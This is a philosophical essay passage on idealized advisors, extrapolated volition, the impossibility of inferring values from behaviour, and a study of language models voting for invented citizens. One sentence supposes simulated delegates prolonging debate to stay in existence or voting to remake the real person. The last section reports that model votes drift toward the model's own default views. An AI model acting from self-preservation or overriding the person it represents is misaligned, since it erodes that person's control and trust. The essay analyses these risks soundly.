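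Norlin's wording avoids this result, because a nurse in 1840 could have understood that water can carry disease if someone had told her. The wording doesn't specify how much teaching to allow. Ana could understand a good deal of ecology after a year of reading and more after twenty, but by then her interests might have changed too. A simulation limited to what Ana could learn still keeps her original abilities, so Rosati's objections apply to it much less than to one that gives her new abilities.

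David Velleman's argument in *Brandt's Definition of 'Good'* (1988) raises a problem even for an advisor given only a modest amount of information. Facts can affect people only when someone presents them in some form, such as words, numbers or pictures, and different presentations of the same facts may move a person differently. If the facts give no reason to prefer one presentation, there may be no single answer to what a person would want if they knew them. The table of mortality rates and the film of the fawn are an example, and a person could easily take in both in a weekend.

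Brandt would answer by making the information as vivid as possible. But some things are much easier to make vivid than others. A filmmaker can show a starving fawn in close-up but would struggle to show the value of an unmanaged forest. The most vivid presentation would therefore favour one side of Ana's question.

Nobody could know everything without major changes to their mind, and in a passage that Campbell quotes, Velleman points out that "there may be many different alterations that would do the trick". One alteration might enlarge Ana's memory, while another might also make her calmer. The resulting advisors could know the same things but want different things for her.

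How much the presentation of the facts matters depends on the question. Alfred will probably stop taking his puppy to the park for its own sake no matter how someone tells him that it is a robot. The choice of presentation also hardly matters if Ana gives the same answer after the table, the film and a long talk with a forester. But if her answers differ, the simulation hasn't established what she would think once informed, because there may be no single answer.

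### Living every life, with or without memory

Sobel's 1994 paper asks how an advisor could find out what different lives are like. Facts about a life may not be enough. Someone can know every fact about raising a child and still be surprised by it. Sobel's central argument can be put like this:

1. An advisor can judge some lives properly only by living them.
2. An advisor who lives several lives in turn either remembers the earlier ones during the later ones or forgets them.
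3. An advisor who remembers doesn't experience the later lives as the person would.
4. An advisor who forgets must get the memories back before comparing the lives, and may then be unable to judge them properly.
5. So neither method gives a comparison that we can trust.

In the first method, the serial model, the advisor lives one life after another. Campbell uses the assassination of John F. Kennedy to illustrate the problem with this. An advisor who lives through 1963 again and again will be shocked by the news only once, while the actual person would be shocked in whichever life they led. Living the same life twice doesn't help either. Loeb adds that repetition can make an advisor bored, bitter or indifferent, which would affect the advisor's reactions to everything that followed.

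In the second method, the amnesia model, the advisor forgets everything before each new life begins. Campbell compares this to a dream that seems real until the sleeper wakes and remembers the dream and everything before it. This lets the advisor experience each life fresh, but Sobel has two worries about what happens when the memories return. First, suddenly remembering a quiet religious life, along with fifty other lives, is very different from living it. The devotion that made it worthwhile may look naive to someone who also remembers being a cheerful atheist. Second, the process could drive the advisor mad. We could stipulate that the advisor stays sane, but perhaps anyone similar enough to the person to speak for them would go mad, and then no suitable advisor would exist.

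Some philosophers reject the first premise. In a 2006 dissertation, Anton Tupa argued that an advisor can judge a life from facts about it without taking up its point of view, and doubted that knowing what something is like amounts to evaluating it. Someone addicted to heroin, for example, may be convinced that it is wonderful. Yudkowsky says he wouldn't want an idealized version of himself to treat the force of that craving as a reason to give him heroin. He wants the future experience to be judged by his present values, including how much weight to give desires he would acquire along the way. This is convincing for heroin, where we already distrust the new desire, but less so for parenthood or religious faith, because someone's present values may be what prevents them from seeing what is good about these.

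Campbell saves the amnesia model by asking the advisor an easier question. His advisor says only which of two lives felt more satisfying, not which is better or which to choose. The advisor can relive both as often as necessary. Each life gets two points for every comparison it wins, one for a tie and none for a loss. Suppose the advisor can't tell whether X or Y felt more satisfying, or whether Y or Z did, but X clearly felt more satisfying than Z. Then X scores 3, Y scores 2 and Z scores 1, so the method produces a ranking even though two of the comparisons were ties.

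Campbell expects all competent judges to agree, because how satisfying a life feels is a fact about that life. He suggests that a laboratory rat might even make the comparison by pressing levers. If a rat could do it, the advisor would not need to be anything like Ana. Campbell accepts that people might not want the most satisfying life. For some people, that life could be a serial killer's, and he hopes that most people would reject it even if they knew how good it felt. Ana could use his method to learn how her possible lives would feel, but to find out which one she should want, or what to do about fawns, she would still need an advisor who shared some of her values.

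### Conflicting advisors and a disappointed one

Sobel's other two objections would apply even if the advisor could compare lives perfectly. People's outlooks change as they age, so one person has many possible advisors. Should we idealize a woman of fifty as she is now, as she was at twenty, or as she might be at eighty, when she would have the most experience? If we choose eighty, we would have to consult every version of her that might exist at that age, and they may disagree.

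Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes an especially awkward disagreement. Suppose you know that if you marry, you will prefer to be single, and if you stay single, you will prefer to be married. The married you and the single you would both give well-informed answers, but whichever answer you follow, you will wish you had followed the other.

A philosopher might accept that some lives can't be ranked against each other. The word "bald" is useful even though it has no exact boundary, and a theory of a person's good could likewise be useful even if it left some lives unranked. This defence seems reasonable if the advisors agree about most choices, but it would be a poor one if they disagreed about most of the decisions on which someone wanted advice.

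The remaining objection is that an advisor accustomed to near-perfection might decide that the actual person would be better off dead. Sobel compares this to how we might see our own future after an accident that severely damaged our minds. We might judge that life by how much we had lost, even though it could be worth living in itself.

Yudkowsky connects this with a known inconsistency in human judgment. People typically weigh losses about two to two and a half times as heavily as equal gains, and any procedure that makes a person's preferences consistent would have to remove this effect. The advisor would then compare the actual person's possible futures with one another instead of with the advisor's own condition, and could recognize that a modest improvement in that person's life would be a pleasure. This would help if the advisor's verdict came from a sense of loss, but not if the advisor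 had acquired higher standards and sincerely found ordinary life worthless. Another reply is that the advisor should recommend improving the person rather than killing them, since someone has already found out how to make the improved version. But a builder may be able to improve a simulated Ana without being able to do anything similar for the real Ana.

### Copying and resetting a simulated Ana

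The same objections apply to computing one person's extrapolated volition, but the standard is lower because a method for finding out what is good can make some mistakes and still be useful. Unlike a living advisor, a simulation can also be copied and restored to an earlier state.

Someone with an emulation of Ana could make a hundred copies of her as she is today and give each copy a different life. One might move in with her daughter's noisy family, while another might live alone near a forest. No copy would remember another's life, so the order of the lives couldn't matter and no copy would be bored by repetition or wake up a hundred times with her past erased. This would remove the distortion in the serial model and some of the danger of madness in the amnesia model.

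But someone still has to compare the lives, and none of the obvious candidates is satisfactory. If the copies rate their own lives, both might say eight out of ten, but the family Ana may mean that she is surrounded by people she loves, and the forest Ana that nobody has interrupted her for a month. If each gives the other's life a three, the scores show only that each has adapted to her own life.

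Alternatively, the builder could give one copy the memories of all the others. That copy would face Sobel's second objection in its original form, because she would be judging a hundred lives from a point of view that none of them contained. She would also acquire thousands of years of memories at once, which would probably harm her sanity.

The third option is to have a fresh copy of today's Ana read reports from the others. She would judge as Ana does now, but only from descriptions, which may not be enough according to the first premise of Sobel's argument. Resetting is most useful here, because the builder could show the reports to a thousand fresh Anas in different orders and styles and count how many preferred each life. If 950 chose the forest, the order and style would matter little, but if only 520 did, the builder would know not to present the forest as what Ana wants. The builder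 can therefore use copies to measure some of the distortion that worried Sobel and Velleman, even where copying can't remove it.

An emulation detailed enough for this might itself be conscious, in which case restoring it to an earlier state could amount to ending someone's life. A language model may avoid that problem, and resetting it only requires a new conversation. But it describes what life near the forest might be like for Ana without living that life, and it draws mainly on other people's accounts, so even if a thousand runs agreed, they could all be repeating the same error.

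### A parliament of selves

Another way to handle the disagreement is to let the different versions of Ana negotiate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a parliament in which delegates represent different moral views. In a version for one person, a computer would extrapolate Ana from several starting ages and along several paths, then appoint some of the resulting Anas as delegates. They would vote on her choices and trade support.

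The parliament gives a definite way to combine many voices, and it needs no amnesia because each member lives only one life. Yudkowsky calls it the best model so far and says that only the available hardware limits the number of voices. But no member has lived all the lives, so members may still misjudge one another's. They could also share the advisor's contempt for ordinary life. If most of the possible paths led to madness, most members of a randomly selected parliament would be mad Anas. And members might pursue their own interests, for example by prolonging the debate to stay in existence or by voting to make the actual Ana more like themselves.

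Voting also has a problem that perfectly sane and honest members wouldn't avoid. Suppose three Anas rank three policies on wild animals.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana the forest hermit | Leave alone | Help where safe | Remake nature |
| Ana the wildlife nurse | Help where safe | Remake nature | Leave alone |
| Ana the ecologist | Remake nature | Leave alone | Help where safe |

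Two of the three members prefer leaving nature alone to helping it, two prefer helping it to remaking it, and two prefer remaking it to leaving it alone. The parliament's preferences are circular, like Francene's among her three cities, even though each member's are consistent. If the parliament votes on two policies at a time, the order of the votes decides which policy wins.

Trading votes could break the circle, since the hermit might care far more than the others and give up votes on other matters to get her way. But we would then need to compare how strongly different Anas care, which is as hard as making the same comparison between different people. Carlsmith objects more generally that supporters of such parliaments rarely describe the rules in detail. They presumably want the best rules, but he doubts anyone could identify those without making value judgments. Asking Ana's parliament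 to choose its own rules wouldn't help, because it would need rules to make that choice.

The parliament seems more useful as a source of evidence. If nearly all the Anas opposed a policy, whatever path they had taken and whatever voting rule we used, the real Ana would learn something important about her values. She would learn much less from a narrow result that a different rule would reverse.

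### Galaxy Joe and the fully informed dog

Unlike the selves in this parliament, Carlsmith's galaxy Joe, who has a galaxy-sized brain, is not recognisably human, and the original Joe can't learn much by questioning him. To explain the appeal of his world of light and mirrors, galaxy Joe says it is a little like happiness and mentions abstract jazz. Asked whether it is conscious, he says the closest short answer is no. Shemmer's requirement would probably rule out galaxy Joe's advice, because the original Joe knows nobody who could check the reasons for it.

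One objection is that galaxy Joe is no longer Joe, but Carlsmith isn't sure this matters. What is valuable relative to Joe could depend on the attitudes of a being who is not Joe, if the two are related in the right way, perhaps through some form of psychological continuity. After all, people often take advice from others. But they usually have some evidence that the adviser has been right before or cares about the same things, and Joe has neither kind of evidence about galaxy Joe, whose world is strange.

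Full information still has an advantage, since nobody can object that a fully informed advisor has overlooked a fact. Carlsmith sees the appeal of this but doubts that it is enough. If the facts Ana knows don't determine what she should want for its own sake, more facts won't either. A galaxy-sized Ana would know what every fawn feels, but would still have to decide how much that matters compared with leaving nature alone.

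Carlsmith makes the same point about a dog as he does about the ant that becomes a god. Fido's owner is deciding whether to have him put down and could ask an all-knowing version of Fido what he truly values. Few owners would give the answer much weight. They would want to know whether Fido is in pain, whether he still eats, and whether he gets up when they come home. Asking an all-knowing version of a rock what it values looks even odder. We could also ask what Fido would want if he were a god, without saying how he would become one, but Carlsmith compares this to asking whether Fido would be rotten if he were an egg.

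He asks whether anything makes humans different. One difference is that Ana, unlike Fido, can want an advisor. She sometimes suspects that she has missed something and wishes she could ask a wiser version of herself. Rosati allows that this could give an advisor authority even if the advisor isn't the same person in the ordinary sense. As Shemmer quotes her, it is enough that the informed point of view addresses the concerns that made the person seek it. An advisor who told Ana whether people can help fawns without wrecking the forest would meet that condition. A galaxy-sized Ana who dismissed the question and recommended patterns of light would have much less claim to her attention, however much she knew.

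## Why matching a person's answers does not fix the idealized answer

An advisor with a claim to Ana's attention would have to start from what she cares about, and a builder has to work that out from what she says and does. Suppose the builder has a simulation that gives Ana's answer to every question anyone could ask her today. It would pass every test of fidelity. It still wouldn't tell the builder what a better-informed Ana would say, and a short formula helps to show why:

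π = p(R)

Here R is what Ana values, and p is everything that turns those values into answers, including her beliefs about the world, her reasoning and her mistakes. The full set of her answers is π = p(R). A fidelity test compares the simulation's π with hers. Idealizing Ana means replacing p with an improved version, p*, and working out p*(R), which requires knowing R. A fidelity score doesn't measure whether the simulation has R right.

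### Two Anas who give the same answer

Ana's "no" about helping wild animals could come from either of two quite different people.

| | First Ana | Second Ana |
|---|---|---|
| What she values (R) | Animals faring well | Nature left untouched |
| How she gets to an answer (p) | Thinks most wild animals live well | Judges the facts correctly |
| Answer today, p(R) | No | No |
| Answer without errors, p*(R) | Yes, where it is safe | No |

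We could tell the real Ana how many fawns die and ask her again, but her answer wouldn't settle what she values. It would only rule out one of the two columns as it stands, because the columns predict different answers. If she now says yes, she may have cared about the animals all along and corrected a mistake, or she may value untouched nature and be saying something she doesn't believe because the numbers upset her. If she still says no, untouched nature may be what matters to her, or she may care about the animals and be refusing to take in bad news. Further questions would make some of these explanations more complicated but wouldn't rule any of them out.

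Everyday behaviour is an especially poor guide to people's views on large questions. The forum post *CEV* (short for "coherent extrapolated volition") describes a fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist, an extreme libertarian and someone who wants only to maximize total happiness. Any of them might be rude or kind, and their behaviour would tell their neighbours little about their ideology. But they would vote differently, and if one of them could redesign the universe, the others would probably find the result hellish. A simulation could match what these people do on almost any ordinary day and still be wrong about what they ultimately want.

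### A proof that behaviour does not reveal values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that such alternative explanations always exist. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring what someone wants from what they do. R gives every action in every situation a score between −1 and 1, and π specifies what the person does in every situation. A planner, p, is any rule that turns an R into a π. They assume that the observer already knows π completely, so watching the person for longer would add nothing.

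They prove that for every π and every R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. The one-line proof takes p to be the planner that ignores R and always produces π. Ana's behaviour is therefore compatible with her valuing anything, if we attribute suitable errors to her.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations that scientists usually use to deal with far-fetched ones, doesn't help here. They describe three absurd pairs that all reproduce a person's behaviour exactly. Idealizing Ana from each pair gives a different result.

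| What Ana values | How she acts on it | Idealized answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Does what she does regardless | None, since every answer is equally good |
| Doing exactly what she does | Perfectly | No |
| Doing anything except what she does | Gets it wrong every time | Yes |

They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would write it out. For any correct pair, running p on R produces π, so no correct pair can be much simpler than π itself. Each absurd pair consists of π plus a line or two of code, which makes it about as simple as a correct pair can be.

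Whichever pair we would consider right, we can reverse everything in R and change the planner so that it treats the reversed values as it used to treat the originals. The two reversals cancel out, so Ana behaves exactly as before, and the program is barely longer. We therefore can't even use simplicity to tell what Ana values from the exact opposite.

Finally, Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the right pair is more complicated than the absurd ones. The right pair has to specify which of a person's many responses are errors, and how large each error is. In one experiment, for example, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's values would have to say how much of each price was due to this effect, which the prices themselves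 don't show. The result also depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right pair is a single character, though they would need to know the right pair first.

No one would build a simulation on the theory that Ana wants the opposite of everything she does. But we reject that theory because of our beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as acting sensibly, not because of anything in her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these beliefs normative assumptions. In practice, the two Anas in the first table are more worrying than the absurd pairs, because both are believable.

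Two accounts of Ana's values that predict the same behaviour can recommend opposite policies on her behalf. This kind of tie would hardly matter in physics, where, as *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out, we can use either of two theories that make exactly the same predictions.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The task is to work out from the table what the person wants. He calls this the "easy goal inference problem" because the setup removes most of the practical difficulties, but he still considers it wide open. A perfectly accurate model of someone also copies their mistakes. To do better than the person, we need to say which parts of their behaviour are mistakes, and we can't identify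 those by making the model more accurate.

### Assumptions that would break the tie

An observer can make progress by assuming something about R or about p. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a player who is serving and gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise. If the observer knows this is what the player wants, and the player's beliefs aren't too strange, the observer can work out from the player's choices what they believe about their chances.

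A more common approach is to assume something about p, for instance that people choose better options more often according to a fixed formula. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an observer trying to infer the values of someone who is still learning what to do. If the observer assumes such a formula, it can estimate the learner's values to within a guaranteed margin, which depends on how often the learner has been in each situation. Under the weaker assumption that the learner's choices eventually become about as good as possible, the observer can find out which action the learner likes best in each situation, but in general nothing about how the learner would rank the rest.

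Christiano thinks simple assumptions about error are good enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city. Ana's question is closer to designing a city. If we assume that she knows her own values and is wrong only about facts, a "yes" after she learns about the fawns would show that she cares how animals fare. If we assume instead that strong emotion distorts people's judgment, a "yes" given just after the film would count for little. Both assumptions are reasonable, and they could produce different idealized Anas from the same answers.

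### Asking her why

Ana's reason for her "no", that nature manages well enough, fits both columns of the first table. It could mean that most of the animals are fine, or that nature needs no justification. A follow-up question would help, so a builder should ask one.

But her explanations are part of her behaviour too, and people can be sincerely wrong about their motives, as Betty was about why she supported her cause. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that what people say about their values can change with the order of the questions. In another study, researchers asked people which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after the researchers argued for one of the answers. So we can take Ana's word for why she said no only if we assume that she knows herself fairly well and that the way we asked didn't influence her much.

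A longer record doesn't remove the need for assumptions. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) argues that even an unlimited personal archive may not be enough to determine which action its owner would prefer, because people with different preferences could have left the same archive. It also recommends keeping a person's declared preferences separate from feelings, quotations and anything an AI has written about the person. This matters for a simulated Ana because the model's own explanation of her "no" could otherwise end up in the record as hers.

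### Looking at how she reasons

*Learning human preferences* distinguishes black-box knowledge, which is knowing what an agent would do in any circumstances, from white-box knowledge, which covers the agent's inner workings. The proof concerns black-box knowledge, so perhaps we could find R by examining the agent's inner workings.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a game of poker. Alice has a very strong hand, which only a pair of tens could beat, but Bob has been playing with great confidence. She calls instead of folding. She may want Bob's money and have concluded from the cards that she will probably win, or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him, and have concluded from his behaviour that she will probably lose. In this hand the two motives are opposites, yet both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code to see whether it used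 the cards or Bob's behaviour. But we would have to be sure that the variables meant what their names suggested, and a human brain has no named variables to read.

An emulation of Ana might still provide good evidence. If she pictured healthy deer whenever she considered the question, and stopped saying no when someone removed that image, we would have reason to think she was the first Ana. But we still wouldn't know whether her distress at the film was an insight or a distortion. Looking inside a language model would show how the model produced Ana's answer, which may be nothing like how Ana produces it.

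Response times are a much cheaper source of evidence about how people reach their answers. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, uses this model of a choice between two options:

log-odds of choosing the first = default + attention × difference in value

Xing proves that choices alone can't separate value, attention and defaults. A default is a tendency to choose an option whatever its value, for example because it comes first. If someone chooses each of two options half the time, the options may be equally good, or the person may not have noticed a large difference between them. When 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, the average response took 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, so response times held information about the size of the difference that a single choice did not. If Ana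 hesitates, it may therefore be because the options seem close to her. But the experimenters could check what hesitation meant because they knew the correct angles, and nobody can check Ana's values in the same way.

### Agreeing on what counts as an error

People constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some normative assumptions. For example, almost everyone thinks Fred wants the box with the diamond in it. A builder could list the errors that nearly everyone recognises and correct only those.

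This reply is more promising than the other two because it is explicit that we have to bring our own assumptions. It would let the builder tell Ana about the fawns, but it wouldn't settle whether she should watch the film, or whether her attachment to untouched nature is one of her values or just a preference for how things already are. People disagree about such cases, both within and across cultures. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. If Ana disagrees with the builder's list of errors, the idealized answer will depend partly on whose list is used.

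### Whether there are values to find

Ana may not have an R at all, since people, unlike Clippy the paperclip robot, have no stored list of values that a builder could hold fixed. Carlsmith doubts that she is instead already following some implicit method for working out her values, which a simulation would only have to complete. There may be a fact about what a person would do in each situation, but treating all of those choices as steps in one plan, with none due to noise or error, is a substantial interpretation. He imagines Bob, who would set up different procedures for settling his values depending on the weather, his breakfast and the order in which he had read certain books. If we asked Bob which of these situations best represents him, his answer might also depend on such circumstances.

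Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, raise a related problem for economists who try to work out what people would choose if they made no errors. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's *Nudge*, one inspiration for this work, describes a cafeteria where customers tend to choose whatever the staff display most prominently. Suppose that a customer takes cake when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is. The cafeteria's director wants to follow his true preference, so she imagines SuperReasoner, who has the customer's tastes and feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all the information ever published.

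SuperReasoner knows exactly what cake will do to his health and how much he will enjoy it. But knowing this may not determine whether the enjoyment is worth the effect on his health. If it doesn't, he still feels drawn to whatever is at the front, and Infante and colleagues can find no principle of good reasoning that he would break by taking it. If we insisted that a rational person must always have a fixed ranking, SuperReasoner would have to make one up, and there would be little reason to say that the customer had it all along.

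The Allais paradox, an example from the theory of choice, shows how someone can resolve an inconsistency without discovering a preference they already had. The statistician Leonard Savage considered four gambles, which he later described as lotteries with a hundred tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
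| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Savage at first preferred gamble 1 to gamble 2, but gamble 4 to gamble 3. This broke the rules of his own theory, because tickets 12 to 100 make no difference to either choice and the two choices are identical on the remaining tickets. He asked himself whether he would give up a certain $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of $2,500,000, decided he wouldn't, and switched to gamble 3. He felt he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues see no reason to think that this was the only correct way to resolve the conflict. He could also have kept gamble 4 and switched from gamble 1 to gamble 2.

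Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, replies that economists can correct people's preferences without assuming that a perfectly rational agent is hidden inside each person. They can rely on structural rationality, which concerns how preferences should fit together, instead of procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason. This makes the project more plausible, but Savage's preferences could have been made to fit together in two ways. Infante and colleagues accept a more modest version of the project. A doctor treating an unconscious patient may have to adjust the patient's inconsistent survey answers until they are consistent enough to use. That is reasonable if the doctor doesn't claim to have found what the patient really wanted. A builder could adjust Ana's answers on the same condition.

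### The order of experiences

Suppose Ana will watch the film of the fawn and spend a day with a forester who defends leaving nature alone. Her view of helping wild animals starts at 2 on a seven-point scale. The film moves her halfway from wherever she is towards 7, and the forester moves her halfway towards 1. If she sees the film first, she goes from 2 to 4.5 and then back to 2.75. If she meets the forester first, she goes from 2 to 1.5 and then up to 4.25. The same two experiences leave her opposed in one order and slightly in favour in the other.

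The numbers are invented, but Carlsmith thinks this could happen even to someone who eventually learns everything. An early experience can also affect which later ones a person has. For example, someone might meet a new partner, move house with her, get to know her friends and start reading what she reads. A simulation could reproduce Ana's response to every experience perfectly and still give two idealized answers, both faithful to her. This kind of unpredictability is part of what Yudkowsky means by spread. To get a single answer, the builder has to choose an order for the experiences, and Ana's present opinions don't determine one.

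Carlsmith allows that the different paths might converge if they continue long enough. Even if they don't, nearly all of them might lead to the same answer on some questions, since few versions of anyone would end up wanting to eat as many bricks as possible. But the paths may well lead to different answers to Ana's question about wild animals.

### Whether an imitation can become wiser

A simulation may also copy Ana's answers without copying whatever would allow her to improve on them. In a thought experiment by Alex Flint, an AI researcher, someone builds a simple imitator of a person by counting, for every word in that person's tweets, how often each other word comes next. An imitator built this way from Ana's letters might reproduce some of her favourite phrases, but it is hard to see what it would mean for a table of word pairs to reflect for a year, or how that could make it wiser.

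A language model trained on the same letters would capture much more. But nobody knows how much a model has to capture before extending the model's reflection amounts to extending Ana's. A final answer that sounds wise can't be enough. If a technique could get wise answers from a one-pixel picture of Ana's face, or from a single "no", the wisdom would have to come from the technique.

High fidelity to Ana's present answers doesn't rule this out. One simulation might match them because it has stored them, and another because it has copied how she forms her opinions. Only the second would reliably respond as she would when she hears about the fawns. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to give the real Ana new information, let her think about it, and see which simulation changes as she does.

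## Attempts to compute what people would want if better informed

Since the 1990s, political scientists have estimated what a better-informed public would think. They look at the opinions of people who already know a lot about politics and assume that others would come to similar opinions if they knew as much. More recently, researchers have had language models work out which votes would serve people best.

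### Estimating informed opinions from a survey

The older method needs a survey that asks people for their opinions, records traits such as age, income and party, and tests their political knowledge. The test mostly covers general facts, such as who holds an important office or which party controls Congress. A researcher then fits an equation of roughly this kind to the answers:

log-odds of support = a + bK + cD + d(K × D)

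K is a person's score on the knowledge test, from 0 to 1, and D stands for their traits. Log-odds express a probability on a scale where 0 means 50% and higher numbers mean support is more likely. The last term, the interaction, lets the effect of knowledge vary with a person's traits. After estimating a, b, c and d from the survey, the researcher sets K to 1 for everyone, keeps their traits the same and calculates each person's new probability of support.

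Suppose a survey asks about helping wild animals, and D is 1 for people who have worked in health care and 0 for everyone else. The invented coefficients are a = −1.5, b = 1, c = 0.2 and d = 0.8. Ana has worked in health care and got a quarter of the knowledge questions right, so her log-odds of support are −0.85, which means a 30% chance. With a perfect score, her log-odds would be 0.5, or a 62% chance. Someone with Ana's score who never worked in health care would go from 22% to 38%.

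The 62% is an estimate for well-informed people who share Ana's traits. A former colleague with the same traits would get the same figure even if she already said yes. Ana's own "no" affects the result only as one of the thousands of answers used to make the estimates.

In *Uninformed Votes*, Bartels (1996) applied a version of this method to surveys from six American presidential elections. On average, a voter's probability of choosing a candidate differed by about ten percentage points from what it would have been with full information. Many of these differences cancelled out across the electorate, but incumbent presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democratic candidates almost two points better.

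*Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (Althaus, 1998) extended the approach to policy questions. In Althaus's later work, which Ahlstrom-Vij (2022) summarizes in *The case for modelled democracy*, full information changed the answers more, by an average of 12.8 points for an individual and 6.5 points for the public as a whole. Ahlstrom-Vij also applies the method to a survey of 2,194 people in the UK, and estimates that full information would have raised support for remaining in the European Union from 49.4% to 54.5%.

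Ahlstrom-Vij points out that choosing which traits belong in D amounts to deciding what makes someone the same political person. If D were empty, everybody would get the same informed opinion, and if it contained all of a person's attitudes, information could hardly change anything. He includes party, religion and union membership. He leaves out authoritarian tendencies, even though they predict political opinions well, because becoming informed may affect whether they develop.

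The same choice would matter a great deal for Ana. If D included her dislike of interference, the method would compare her with informed people who also dislike it, and many of them might still say no. If D left it out, the method might estimate that she would be in favour. More survey data would make both estimates more precise, but the researcher couldn't use it to determine which estimate described Ana.

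### Whether informed people can stand in for the rest

The method assumes that uninformed people, if they knew more, would think what informed people with the same traits think. But informed people may also differ in ways the survey doesn't record, such as being more curious, trusting institutions more or enjoying arguments. The problem is clear with wild animals, since many of the people who know how fawns die probably learned it because they already cared about deer. Raising Ana's score to the maximum could then give her their concern for deer along with their knowledge.

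It also isn't clear that a civics test measures the right knowledge. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that people who can name foreign leaders usually know a lot else about politics, and that scores on even short tests are consistent with interviewers' impressions of how informed people are. That is a fair defence for a vote on the European Union, but it is much weaker for Ana, because she could learn the name of every Supreme Court justice without learning anything about deer.

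Following people as they learn is one way to separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of being the kind of person who has it. In *The Varying Role of Voter Information Across Democratic Societies*, Sekhon asks how a voter would have voted if she had been better informed. He matched people who were similar at the start of an election campaign and compared those who became better informed with those who did not. In the United States, the two groups' voting intentions differed in September but no longer differed by election day, while in Mexico the difference remained.

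Sekhon's explanation is that established parties, interest groups and campaigns give American voters enough cues to vote as their better-informed neighbours do. He doesn't claim that they vote as they would with perfect information, and a few months of learning is a much smaller change than a perfect score. So his result doesn't contradict Bartels's ten-point gap, but it suggests that some of the gap comes from differences between informed and uninformed voters other than what they know. Cues also work best on familiar questions. Hardly anyone has told Ana what people like her think about wild animals, so learning the facts could change her answer more than it changed Jane's vote.

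A deliberative poll offers a more direct check, because its participants actually receive information and discuss it. *Knowledge and collective preferences* (Sturgis, 2003) compared the two methods on the same sample of people and found broadly similar estimates. Both methods indicated that political awareness strongly affects individual opinions across a range of policy areas. In both, the individual changes largely cancelled out, so collective opinion usually shifted only modestly, though it shifted substantially on a significant minority of issues.

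This is encouraging, since the regression estimates what people would think without observing anyone change their mind. But the two methods will agree almost automatically where both predict little change, so issues with large shifts are a better test. Agreement about the public as a whole also doesn't show that the regression can identify which people would change. It could correctly predict that one person in ten would switch sides but be wrong about whether Ana is one of them.

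The deliberative poll may also not be the right benchmark. Ahlstrom-Vij, following Althaus, argues that being informed involves habits of thought and background knowledge that nobody acquires in a couple of days. If so, the regression estimates the views of a version of the person further from the actual person than the poll can produce, and no one has observed that version to check the estimates.

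### One hundred invented voters

Language models make it possible to skip the survey. *From Delegates to Trustees* uses them both to describe the voters and to work out what would be good for them. GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 imaginary Americans (39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents). GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku then voted on their behalf. Newer models have since replaced all four.

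The votes covered fifteen policies. Ten were contested, such as raising immigration or the minimum wage. The other five were on topics where experts largely agree (carbon emissions, genetically modified food, vaccination, water fluoridation and free trade). The researchers also gave the models a reversed version of each policy, so a voter who supports one version should normally oppose the other.

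As a delegate, the model simply predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it did not choose a vote directly. It gave scores from 0 to 100 for how good it would be for the person if the policy passed and if it failed, and a formula turned the scores into a vote. Some prompts asked for a score for each of six five-year periods, and others for one short-term and one long-term score. The formulas for combining them are:

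U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

U = (1 − w) × short-term score + w × long-term score

The trustee votes yes if U is higher when the policy passes than when it fails. With α close to 1, benefits in thirty years count almost as much as benefits now. With w close to 1, only the long term counts. (The paper prints the second formula with α as the weight on the short term, but its results treat α = 1 as the long-term condition for both formulas, so this is probably a slip.)

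Maria, one of the invented voters, is a Republican who manages an arts organisation and looks after her elderly parents. If universal healthcare passes, the model gives her a score of 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term. If it fails, her scores are 75 and 50. With a weight of w on the long-term score, the totals are 55 + 15w for yes and 75 − 25w for no, so her vote changes from no to yes once w exceeds one half. The delegate predicted that she would vote no.

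Margaret, also a Republican, is in poor health and helps to support her daughter and grandchildren. A government pension for everyone over 65 gets scores of 85 and 90 if it passes and 50 and 40 if it fails, so the trustee votes yes however the short and long term are weighted. The delegate votes no because Margaret believes in self-reliance. The votes differ because the model's reasoning about her welfare covers money, health and family but not that belief. If Margaret were more patient but kept the same convictions, she might still vote no.

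### How much the voter still matters

The researchers also asked each model, without reference to any voter, whether each policy would be good for society, and compared this default answer with the model's votes. On the contested policies, GPT-4o's votes matched its default 63% of the time when it acted as a delegate and 83% of the time when it acted as a trustee giving most weight to the long term. Agreement also rose for the other models, from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet, from 65% to 78% for Claude Haiku and from 62% to 73% for GPT-4o mini.

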